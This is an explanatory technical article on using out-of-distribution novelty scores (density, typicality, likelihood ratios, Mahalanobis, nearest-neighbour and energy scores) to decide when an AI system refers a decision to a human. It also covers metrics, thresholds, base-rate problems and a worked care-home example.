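# Out-of-distribution detection as a trigger for referring AI decisions to humans

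## Spotting unfamiliar cases and sending them to a person

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning concerned with recognising inputs unlike those a system learned from. A medical classifier, for instance, learns from a set of X-rays with known diagnoses. Statisticians treat that set as a sample from a distribution, which specifies how probable each kind of X-ray is. A new X-ray from the same distribution is in-distribution, and one from a different distribution is out-of-distribution, or OOD. A system that is accurate on familiar data may be less accurate on unfamiliar data. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and then did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

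Detection can also decide who handles a case. For each new input, a program computes a novelty score, a number meant to rise as the input departs from the training data. (Some scores measure distance from the training examples, others the system's lack of confidence.) The builder picks a threshold. Below it the system acts on its own answer, and from the threshold upwards a person takes over, which is called referral. With S(x) for the score of an input x and λ for the threshold, the rule is:

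- if S(x) ≥ λ, refer x to a person;
- if S(x) < λ, act on the system's own answer.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, uses this form for the detection step. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reverses the sign, so a high score means the input is familiar.

People want such a trigger because nobody can supervise every decision a deployed system makes or list in advance every situation it will meet. Plaut proposes that the system ask for help when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and act cautiously until help arrives, so that one person might supervise many systems. The underlying concern is about a decade old in deep learning. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, describe a diagnosis model that confidently answers difficult cases it should flag for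 a human.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Zhang and colleagues say that earlier work, including the founding papers, never defined OOD exactly. They define a distribution as OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any share δ below 1, some region of inputs and labels contains more than δ of the new distribution's probability and a vanishingly small amount of the training distribution's. For example, pictures of cars are OOD relative to a collection of labelled animal pictures, because a car and its label have zero probability in that collection.

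The definition suits cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs are clearly separate, but real inputs often depart from the training data by degrees. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened an image classifier's test photographs in steps. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The classifier still gets most photographs right at 80.4%, so whether they count as out-of-distribution depends on where someone chooses to set the boundary.

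Researchers agree on two broad kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and is now used at night. In a semantic shift, some inputs belong to none of the categories the model was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that has no correct label to give when it receives an airplane.

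Hodge and colleagues also describe concept shift, in which p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes because new knowledge has changed what a label means. They classify it as semantic shift. It deserves separate attention in referral because the inputs look the same as before, so a score that depends only on the input cannot detect the shift.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all. In most benchmark work, a detector is supposed to flag only new categories. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. *COOkeD* (2025) likewise counts altered images of known classes as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to handle them. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that a minority would reject such images too, since accuracy often drops on them. *Full-Spectrum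 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reported that the leading methods of the time relied heavily on covariate shift even though their designers meant them to detect semantic shift, so they could easily mistake familiar content in an unusual style for something new.

OOD inputs also vary in how far they lie from the training data. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, such as airplane, bird and truck. Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near OOD for this set. They count handwritten digits and patches of texture as far OOD, because these differ in both subject and low-level appearance. Sorting by meaning did not work for ImageNet's thousand categories, so the team grouped those test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Far" in the ImageNet benchmark therefore partly means "easy for current methods",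 which matters when interpreting a detector's good results on it.

### Measuring a detector

OOD detectors are usually summarized by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more novel than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two familiar requests score 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD requests score 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD request scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged as the threshold moves.

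In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the AUROC fell as the unfamiliar data became more similar to the training data. They trained a grammar tagger on newspaper text. Its score distinguished tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper text.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. If 95 of 100 familiar requests pass, and 40 of 100 OOD requests pass with them, FPR@95 is 40%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses this definition, in which a "positive" is an in-distribution input. Zhang and colleagues use the same name for a measure that is not interchangeable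 with this one. They call the OOD input the positive, so they report the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

A builder can find the threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs from familiar data alone. The other half of the measure depends on which strange inputs turn up. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, put the difficulty in one formula. By a lemma that Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933, the best possible score for telling the two groups apart is the ratio

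p_ood(x) / p_id(x),

the density of the input among OOD cases divided by its density among familiar ones. At any given rate of false alarms, no other score catches more OOD inputs. But before deployment nobody knows the numerator. The ratio also contains nothing about the system's task, or about what a mistake would cost.

### Three questions, one number

That omission matters because people use novelty scores to answer three separate questions: whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the system is likely to be wrong, and whether there is a settled view of what the system should do.

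Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors as two related problems, though they tried the same score on both. Guérin and colleagues separated the two, defining an error as a case where the system's answer f(x) differs from the true answer Ω(x) and noting that a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of every image, and ran it on 27 OOD datasets with two networks. When the OOD images showed new categories, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in over half the runs, because the network also made errors on familiar images. When the OOD images were only altered, the detector also rejected many correct answers.

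Later work gives more reasons to treat detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting likely errors as separate tasks. Li and colleagues observe that a classifier can have low confidence in its label for an ordinary image and high confidence in its label for an image of something absent from its training data. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled. The methods that were good at spotting out-of-distribution inputs were mostly not the ones that were good at finding avoidable error, meaning error that a better predictor would not make. In aviation, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate monitors for a runway-detection system: one for conditions outside those the designers intended, one for inputs unlike the training data, and one for signs that the model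 is failing.

None of those monitors checks for an unsettled question of value unless the operating conditions include it. The definition of error doesn't help either, because it assumes there is a true answer Ω(x) to compare with the system's own. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and now finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or neutral, and all three fit the robot's training data equally well. An ethically novel situation likewise raises a value question that the system's training and instructions do not settle. A novelty score could detect the vase because it is a new object, but an ethically novel situation can also arise from entirely ordinary inputs.

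### A care-home assistant

An invented example shows how the questions differ. A care home runs an assistant that handles requests from residents, and from relatives and staff on their behalf. The assistant has learned from several years of these requests and has written instructions from the home.

In case A, a resident asks for her supper half an hour later than usual. She speaks a dialect that is not in the training data. The request is routine, and anyone who understands it knows what to do.

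In case B, a daughter writes that her mother keeps refusing to take her tablets. She asks the assistant to speak in the voice of her mother's dead husband and coax her mother into taking them. The words and topics in the request are all common, but neither the training data nor the instructions settle whether the assistant may do this.

Case C joins the two: the request for the dead husband's voice comes in the unfamiliar dialect.

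In Case D, a resident turns down a treatment her doctor recommends. The home has handled hundreds of refusals and has a procedure for them, but people still disagree about how much weight to give her wishes against her health. This is moral ambiguity, a conflict between known considerations, and it can arise even in a familiar case.

| Case | Does the input look unfamiliar? | Is the value question new? |
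| --- | --- | --- |
| A: late supper, in dialect | Yes | No |
| B: dead husband's voice, plain words | No | Yes |
| C: dead husband's voice, in dialect | Yes | Yes |
| D: refusal of treatment | No | No, but people contest it |

Scoring requests only on their wording would send cases A and C to a person and let B through. Referring C would be right, but for a reason unrelated to the husband's voice. Case D may well need a person too, for reasons other than novelty.

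### When the cases that matter are rare

Even a detector that responded to ethical novelty would produce mostly false alarms if novel cases were rare. Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 decisions, of which 10 are ethically novel. Suppose also, generously, that the detector flags 80% of the novel cases and only 5% of the rest, the false-alarm rate that the FPR@95 threshold allows by construction. It would then refer 8 novel cases, miss 2, and refer about 500 of the other 9,990 decisions. Only about one in 63 of the referrals sent to staff would be ethically novel.

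In general, if a share π of decisions is ethically novel and the detector flags a share r of those and a share f of the others, the share of referrals that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With π at 0.001, this comes to 1.6%. AUROC does not depend on π, so it cannot show the problem, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that it is a poor guide when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If this detector's curve is drawn with straight lines through its one known setting, its AUROC is 0.875, which counts as "good" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offer in a footnote and call debatable.

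The detector is still useful. If staff picked 508 decisions at random, they would find an average of about 0.5 ethically novel cases, whereas the detector's 508 referrals include 8. At five minutes each, reviewing the referrals takes about 42 hours, compared with 833 for checking every decision. The greater danger is that, after the first few dozen late suppers, a reviewer who has learned that 62 in 63 referrals are harmless may let the daughter's message through without checking it properly.

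Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would generally miss more of the 10 unfamiliar cases. To still catch 8 of them and have half of its referrals be correct, it could produce only 8 false alarms among the 9,990 ordinary decisions, a rate of 0.08% instead of 5%.

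## How the novelty scores are computed

The choice of score affects how far the builder can reduce missed cases without adding false alarms. The scores in use differ mainly in what they are computed from. Some need a separate model of the inputs, built without reference to the system's task. Others reuse numbers that a trained classifier already computes while producing its answer. In the formulas below, a higher S still means a more novel input, whatever sign the original paper used, and log is the natural logarithm.

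### Density

The most direct approach is to estimate how probable each input is and refer the improbable ones. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit it to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. The builder trains a generative model, which is a model of what inputs look like, on the training inputs without their labels. Training adjusts the model to make those inputs as probable as possible. For a new input x the model returns a density p(x), also called the likelihood, and the score is

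S(x) = −log p(x).

An input with a low log-likelihood therefore gets a high score and goes to a person.

Generative models arrive at p(x) in different ways. An autoregressive model treats the input as a sequence x_1, …, x_D of pixels, letters or words, and predicts each item from the ones before it. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the items that actually occur:

log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1}).

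Suppose such a model reads three letters of DNA and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. These multiply to 0.01, so the log-likelihood is about −4.6. Real inputs are much larger. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so if the model gave each one a probability of 0.37, the log-likelihood would be roughly −3,000.

A normalizing flow is a reversible function g that turns each input into a point u = g(x) with the same number of dimensions. Training shapes g so that the points from familiar inputs follow a simple distribution p_U, usually a Gaussian (the bell curve, extended to many dimensions). The density of the input then follows exactly:

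log p(x) = log p_U(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|.

The last term corrects for how g stretches or squeezes space. In one dimension, if g doubles every number, it spreads the inputs over twice the length, so the inputs are twice as dense as the outputs and the correction is log 2.

A variational autoencoder assumes that each input comes from a short hidden code u. Its exact likelihood would require adding up the contributions of all possible codes, which takes too long, so training produces a second network q(u|x) that estimates which codes could have led to x. The two networks together give a lower bound:

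log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|u)] − KL(q(u|x) ‖ p(u)).

The first term on the right is high when the codes reconstruct the input well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as the codes for this input differ more from the codes the model expects in general. Because the bound lies at or below the true value, a score based on it can make an input look more novel than the model implies, but never less. Sampling more codes gives a closer approximation. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) leaves out generative adversarial networks, a kind of image generator, because their likelihoods are hard even to approximate.

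A density score needs no labels and no access to the system that makes the decisions. But it assumes that familiar inputs have higher density than unfamiliar ones. That can be wrong even for a perfectly fitted model, because in many dimensions the model may almost never draw a sample from the densest region.

### Typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues' remedy is to flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. They start from the entropy H of the model, which is the average of −log p(x) over inputs drawn from the model itself. A sequence of N inputs belongs to the typical set if its own average comes within a small margin ε of that figure:

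H − ε ≤ (1/N) Σ_n −log p(x_n) ≤ H + ε.

For large enough N, nearly every sequence drawn from the model satisfies this. A new batch of M inputs therefore gets the score

S(x_1, …, x_M) = | (1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H |.

No formula gives H for a neural network, so the builder has to estimate it. Nalisnick and colleagues tried drawing samples from the model, then settled on averaging −log p over the training inputs. To set the threshold, they take familiar inputs that the model did not train on, draw 50 random batches of size M from them with replacement, and compute S for each. The threshold is the 99th percentile of those values. All of this happens before deployment. Scoring a new batch then requires computing one likelihood per input and taking an average.

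A typicality score can flag an image that a density score would accept. Suppose familiar images have an average −log p of 3,000, and the system refers a single image if its typicality score, the distance from that average, is above 400. A new image at 2,000 has a higher density than the average training image, so a system using density alone would act on its own answer. Its typicality score is 1,000, so a system using typicality refers it. An image at 4,000 also has a typicality score of 1,000, but its density is low, so both methods refer it.

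Scoring images in batches makes referral harder. If the images at 2,000 and 4,000 arrive together, their average is 3,000, so the score is 0 and neither is referred. A high batch score also doesn't show which images a person should review. A system that refers individual decisions would have to set M = 1, which the formula allows, and would lose the extra evidence that averaging provides.

The test can also miss unfamiliar inputs at any batch size because it uses only their likelihoods. A set of unfamiliar images passes if its average is near 3,000. Nalisnick and colleagues state that, with enough data, the test detects any other distribution unless that distribution's typical set lies inside the model's.

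### Likelihood ratios

Ren and colleagues (2019) attribute the problem with density scores to background statistics. In their model of bacterial DNA, the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on the share of its letters that were G or C. That share varies widely among bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a sequence belongs to a species in the training data, so an unfamiliar sequence could score as familiar because of its share of G and C.

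Their correction assumes that every input has a background part x_B, such as the sky behind an object or the common words in a text, and a semantic part x_S with the patterns specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). Nobody can usually split a real input this way. The builder instead trains a second model, p₀, that captures the background but not the patterns, and scores the input by

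S(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x).

If both models give the background the same probability, it cancels, leaving log p₀(x_S) − log p(x_S).

The background model has the same design as the main one but trains on damaged copies of the same inputs. A program replaces the item at each position in an input with probability μ. The right amount of damage removes the specific patterns but preserves the general statistics. Ren and colleagues write that the replacement is always a different letter, but their pseudocode draws from the whole alphabet, so a quarter of the chosen DNA letters would stay the same. They mostly use a μ between 0.1 and 0.2, and sometimes add a penalty on large weights, which also keeps the background model from learning fine detail.

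This invented example has two images, a plain one unlike anything in the training data and a detailed one of a familiar kind.

| Image | log p(x) | log p₀(x) | Density score | Ratio score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, unfamiliar | −2,000 | −1,990 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Detailed, familiar | −3,000 | −3,200 | 3,000 | −200 |

The density score ranks the familiar picture as more novel than the plain one because the familiar picture has more detail, and each hard-to-predict pixel lowers the likelihood. The ratio score reverses the order because training on intact images made the familiar picture much more probable than training on damaged images did, but made no difference to the plain picture's likelihood.

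The formula has the same form as the best possible score described earlier, which divides an input's density among OOD cases by its density among familiar ones. The OOD density is unknown, so the formula uses the density among damaged training inputs instead. If both models are accurate, the ratio is therefore the best possible detector of damaged training inputs. How well it detects real OOD inputs depends on whether they resemble the damaged ones in the relevant way.

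The other weak point is the cancellation. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects that both models must capture the background equally well, and that the method needs extra training and a background model suited to each kind of data. The method also requires choosing the damage rate μ, which Ren and colleagues tune on a small set of OOD inputs different from their test inputs. Where no such set exists, they simulate one by altering 2% of the items in familiar inputs. For a model of clothing photographs, tuning gave a rate of 0.3 with real OOD images and 0.1 with simulated ones.

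### Distance between features

Computing a novelty score takes less work when the system already contains a trained classifier. Before giving its answer, the classifier's network turns each input into a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them. Most methods take the features from the penultimate layer, the last step before the output. Inputs that the classifier treats alike tend to have similar features, so a builder can score a new input by measuring how far its features lie from those of the training data.

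Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian to each category. They run the labelled training inputs through the network, average the features of each category c to get its mean μ_c, and compute one covariance matrix Σ for all categories. The covariance matrix holds the variance of each feature within categories and the extent to which features vary together. With z for the features of the new input, the score is

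S(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category mean. (Papers on OOD detection usually drop the word "squared".)

The covariance matters because features vary by very different amounts. If a single category has its mean at (0, 0) and two independent features with variances 1 and 100, the point (3, 0) scores 3²/1 = 9 and the point (0, 10) scores 10²/100 = 1. The second point is more than three times as far from the mean in straight-line distance, but it is only one standard deviation away, while the first is three. With a threshold of 6, the system would refer (3, 0) to a human and handle (0, 10) itself.

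Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of each category might follow a Gaussian distribution. Their reason is that if they do, and the categories share the same covariance, the probabilities of the categories have exactly the mathematical form that a standard classifier outputs. But a classifier can also output probabilities of that form when its features are not Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a standard test of normality to the features of a trained network and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every category.

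Lee and colleagues also describe two optional refinements. Before scoring, the program can shift every pixel slightly to bring the input closer to its nearest category. They expect this shift to affect familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. The program can also compute the score at several layers of the network and add the results, using weights that a small separate model learns from validation examples.

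A distance score is easy to update once people have labelled enough referred cases of a new kind. The builder computes the mean of those cases, adds it to the list of means and adjusts the shared covariance, without retraining the network. In the two-dimensional example, if the new category has its mean at (4, 0) and the same variances, the point (3, 0) scores 1 instead of 9, and the system stops referring it.

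#### The relative version

Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction in feature space, including many that don't help distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with artificial data that has 1,024 features. Only the first is informative. It centres on −1 for one category and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25, while new kinds of input centre on −3 or +3. The other 1,023 features have the same distribution for all inputs.

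Each uninformative feature adds about 1 to the distance on average. Together they add about 1,023, with a standard deviation of about 45 across inputs. For an unfamiliar input at +3, the informative feature adds another (3 − 1)²/0.25² = 64. That is a large signal by itself, but not compared with the random variation in the rest of the sum, so many familiar inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones.

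The proposed fix is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance to it:

S(x) = min_c [MD_c(z) − MD₀(z)],

where MD_c is the squared distance to category c and MD₀ is the squared distance to the overall Gaussian. For the 1,023 uninformative features the two Gaussians are almost identical, so their contributions cancel. Along the informative feature, the overall Gaussian has its mean at 0 and a variance of about 1.06. An input at +3 scores 64 − 8.5, or about 55, and one at +1 scores 0 − 0.9, or about −1. Almost none of the random variation remains.

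Scoring by relative distance amounts to applying the likelihood ratio method to features. The log of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half the squared distance, so ranking inputs by relative distance is the same as ranking them by the ratio of the overall density to the density of the best-fitting category. The overall Gaussian serves as the background model and doesn't require choosing a damage rate.

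#### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussians and compare the new input with individual training examples. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run every training input through the network, divide each list of features by its length so that it becomes a vector of length 1, and store the results.
2. Do the same for the new input to get its normalized features z*.
3. Compute the ordinary straight-line distance from z* to each stored vector, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
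4. Take the k-th smallest distance as the score, S(x) = ‖z* − z_(k)‖.

The choice of k determines how many training examples must be close to an input before it counts as familiar. Suppose an input's four nearest training examples are at distances 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. With k = 1 the score is 0.1, and the input looks familiar because of a single training example, which may itself have been a mistake. With k = 3 the score is 0.7, so the input looks less familiar. Sun and colleagues used a validation procedure to pick k from a list of values between 1 and 5,000. They chose 50 for the ten-category CIFAR-10 and 200 for a version with a hundred categories.

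Normalizing discards the length of the feature vector and keeps its direction. The points (3, 0) and (30, 0) both become (1, 0), so the distance between them is zero. No two normalized points can be more than 2 apart. Sun and colleagues consider this step essential. They also recommend features from a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same category together and pushes different categories apart.

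The method assumes nothing about the shape of the clusters, but the system must store the features of the training data and search them for every decision. Sun and colleagues say that approximate search software completes each search in milliseconds, even with billions of stored images.

All the feature scores rely on the network placing unfamiliar inputs away from the training data. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. A classifier trained only to tell trucks from cars learns features for that distinction, and a dog may share enough of them to be placed among the trucks. The dog's features are then close to the training data, whichever distance formula the builder picks.

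### Softmax confidence and energy

The cheapest scores use only the classifier's final output. For K categories the network produces K raw numbers f_1(x), …, f_K(x), the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(i|x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline takes the largest of these probabilities as the system's confidence and flags inputs for which it is low. As a novelty score, this is

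S(x) = 1 − max_i p(i|x).

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. With two categories, logits of (10, 0) and (2, −8) both give the first category a probability of 1/(1 + e^−10), or about 0.99995, because the gap is 10 in each case. Both logits are 8 lower for the second input, perhaps because it shows little of what the network associates with either category, but the softmax probabilities don't reflect this.

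The energy score keeps it. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define

E(x) = −T log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)/T),

where T is a positive setting called the temperature, equal to 1 in what follows. The sum is dominated by its largest term, so the energy is close to minus the largest logit. For (10, 0) it is about −10, and for (2, −8) about −2. The second energy is higher, which marks the second input as more novel. With a threshold of −5, the system would handle the first case itself and refer the second, although its confidence in its answer is identical. Liu and colleagues show the same thing with two real images, a photograph of a familiar kind and a picture of a house number. The confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, and the energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

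The two scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability, with T = 1, gives

log max_i p(i|x) = E(x) + max_i f_i(x).

In the example, −10 + 10 and −2 + 2 both come to about 0. Liu and colleagues conclude that softmax confidence loses useful information contained in the energy, because familiar inputs tend to have lower energies and higher maximum logits, and adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

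It is less clear that energy measures familiarity, because the ordinary training loss depends only on the network's probabilities. Adding the same number to all the logits of an input changes its energy but not its probabilities, so two networks could give identical probabilities for every input and rank the inputs by energy in opposite orders. Liu and colleagues relate energy to density through the formula p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)/T) and argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of the training inputs. Training raises the logit of the right category and lowers the others, and a small training step on the logits does lower the energy once the right category has more than half the probability. The score works to the extent that real networks happen to learn larger logits for familiar inputs.

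Builders who don't want to depend on that can train for it. Liu and colleagues continue the training of a classifier with an added penalty, using familiar inputs x_in and a collection of unrelated inputs x_out:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))².

The first term penalizes a familiar input whose energy is above the margin m_in, and the second penalizes an unrelated input whose energy is below m_out. The drawback is that someone has to supply the unrelated inputs, and the network learns to separate familiar cases from those particular inputs.

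#### Combining logits and features

Recent methods often alter or combine these ingredients. ReAct, for example, caps unusually large feature values and then recomputes the logits. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) starts from the fact that a classifier computes each category's logit by multiplying the features z by a weight vector w_c. Suppose there are two features, every weight vector gives the second a weight of zero, and no training input had a second feature above 5. Then (3, 0) and (3, 50) have the same logits, so neither softmax confidence nor energy can distinguish them, but a distance score could.

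Their method splits z into a part along the weight vector of the predicted category and a remainder at right angles to it. The builder calculates the average direction of the remainder for each category from a small sample of training data. A new input gets one score for its energy and another for the angle between its remainder and the average direction for its predicted category. The program standardizes both scores using their means and standard deviations on the training data, then adds them.

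Yang and colleagues overstate the point when they say that logit scores use only the part of z along the predicted category's weights, because the logits of the other categories usually depend on the remainder too. Only features at right angles to every weight vector have no effect on the logits. One part of the sum can also offset the other, so a single kind of abnormality does not always trigger detection, as it would if the sum worked like the "or" that Yang and colleagues describe. For example, an input scores as perfectly ordinary if its remainder is three standard deviations more unusual than average but its energy is three standard deviations more familiar.

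### Setting the threshold from familiar data

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. An energy of −5 may be normal for one network and extreme for another. The usual procedure is to compute the score for a set of familiar inputs and set the threshold so that an acceptable share of them would be referred.

Suppose the builder of the care home's assistant has set aside 1,000 past requests. The builder computes S for each, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets λ just above the 950th. About 5% of future familiar requests should then go to staff. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives the same rule for the nearest-neighbour score, setting the threshold at the n(1 − α)-th smallest distance, where n is the number of reference inputs and α is the tolerated false-alarm rate. The builder can also choose λ based on how many requests staff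 have time to review. If they can review 20 in every 1,000, the builder sets λ just above the 980th score.

The requests set aside should be ones that no part of the system trained on. A generative model usually gives its own training inputs somewhat higher likelihoods than fresh inputs of the same kind, which is why Nalisnick and colleagues insist on separate data. A threshold based on the training inputs would therefore be too low, and too many familiar cases would exceed it. Nearest-neighbour scores add another problem, because each stored example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, unless the program leaves it out.

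Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. At a 5% rate, 50 of 1,000 requests score above the threshold, which is enough to estimate the true rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. In the earlier example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08% for half of the referrals to be correct. At that rate, only 8 of 10,000 requests would score above the threshold, and the true rate could easily be half or one and a half times what the builder intended.

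The procedure controls false alarms only while familiar requests stay the same. If the home admits several residents who speak the dialect from case A, the share of routine requests sent to staff will rise, and someone will have to recalibrate the threshold. Some published methods use OOD data earlier, to choose settings such as the damage rate in the likelihood ratio, so a detector can depend on OOD data even if its threshold was set on familiar data alone.

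What a builder can use in practice depends on access. Every score in the table also needs familiar inputs for the threshold.

| Score | Needed from the deployed classifier | Needed from the training data | Separate model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Density | Nothing | Inputs, for fitting | One generative model |
| Typicality | Nothing | Inputs, for fitting and for the average likelihood | One generative model |
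| Likelihood ratio | Nothing | Inputs, intact and damaged, for fitting | Two generative models |
| Mahalanobis, plain or relative | Features | Labelled inputs, for the means and covariances | None |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | Features of the training inputs, kept in storage | None |
| Softmax confidence | Output probabilities | Nothing | None |
| Energy | Logits | Nothing | None |

A company that uses a model through an API that returns only final answers can't access the model's features or logits. To compute a novelty score, it would have to fit its own generative model or use features from another network. The score would then measure how unfamiliar an input is to that substitute, which may have been trained on quite different data.

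## What mathematics says a novelty score can detect

A detector can fail because its builder had too little data or fitted a poor model. Several mathematical results describe failures that would remain even with unlimited familiar data and a perfect model of it. Each result depends on assumptions, and some results rule out less than they first appear to.

### The shell where samples fall

In high dimensions, the input with the highest density can be one that the model would almost never produce. For example, a standard Gaussian in d = 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, has its highest density at the centre. Every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, so a sample's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each. The distance is therefore about √3,072 ≈ 55.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and nearly all samples lie in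 a thin shell between radius 53 and 58.

At distance r from the centre, the log-density is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − r²/2.

The last term is zero at the centre and about −1,536 for a typical sample. The log-density at the centre is therefore about 1,536 nats higher (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), so the density is higher by a factor of about e^1536. Samples still don't fall there, because the region near the centre has so little volume. Between radius 27.7 and radius 55.4, the density drops by a factor of e^1152, but the volume of a thin shell grows by a factor of 2^3071, or about e^2129. The outer shell therefore holds about e^977 times as much probability as an inner shell of the same thickness.

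Nalisnick and colleagues picture the centre of the distribution as a plain grey image. Samples from the model all look like static, not plain grey, yet a density score would rank plain grey as the most familiar image possible. They report a similar result for a network trained on clothing photographs. An all-black image had the highest density of any input tested, but the network never generated one.

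The shell is this Gaussian's typical set. For a single input, the condition given earlier for typicality reduces to

½ |d − r²| ≤ ε.

The average −log p of a sample is 4,359, while the plain grey image at the centre has a −log p of 2,823. The −log p of a sample varies by about 39 either side of the average, so even a generous margin of ε = 118 excludes the grey image.

However, the test accepts anything at the right radius. Consider a plain image in which every number is one standard deviation above grey, (1, 1, …, 1). Its squared length is exactly 3,072, so its typicality score is 0, although nobody would mistake it for static. A different test could catch it. The average of a sample's coordinates is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.018, so an image whose average is 1 lies 55 standard deviations out. But the plain grey image has an average of exactly 0 and would pass that test.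 Li and colleagues compare these two tests to argue that typicality also depends on what someone chooses to measure. (They write as if points on the sphere of radius √d fail the second test in general. Most of them pass it, including nearly all real samples.)

### Distances that are nearly equal

High dimensions also affect scores that measure the distance between inputs. Two independent samples from the same standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions are about √6,144 ≈ 78.4 apart, and the standard deviation of that distance is about 1, or 1.3% of the average. In two dimensions, the standard deviation is more than half the average distance. The relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(2d), where d is the number of dimensions.

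With 50,000 training samples, the nearest sample to a new input of a familiar kind would be about 75 away and the farthest about 82, so being the nearest neighbour means very little. The plain grey image is only about 55 from almost every training sample, closer than the samples are to one another. A nearest-neighbour score computed on the raw numbers would therefore rate the grey image as more familiar than any real sample.

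The same effect can make detection easier. If unfamiliar inputs have a standard deviation of 1.1 in every coordinate instead of 1, their distance to a training sample averages 82.4, four standard deviations above the average of 78.4 for familiar inputs. If they differ by ten standard deviations in a single coordinate, the average rises only to 79.0. Raw distances are therefore good at detecting slight differences spread over many coordinates but poor at detecting a large difference in one. This is also why the single informative feature was obscured by 1,023 others in the earlier Mahalanobis example.

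These results are weaker for real images, because their pixels are far from independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and many researchers think natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. If familiar images varied along only 20 independent directions, distances between them would have a spread of about 16%, and log density would be only 10 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample. An unfamiliar image could also be detectable because it lies off the surface.

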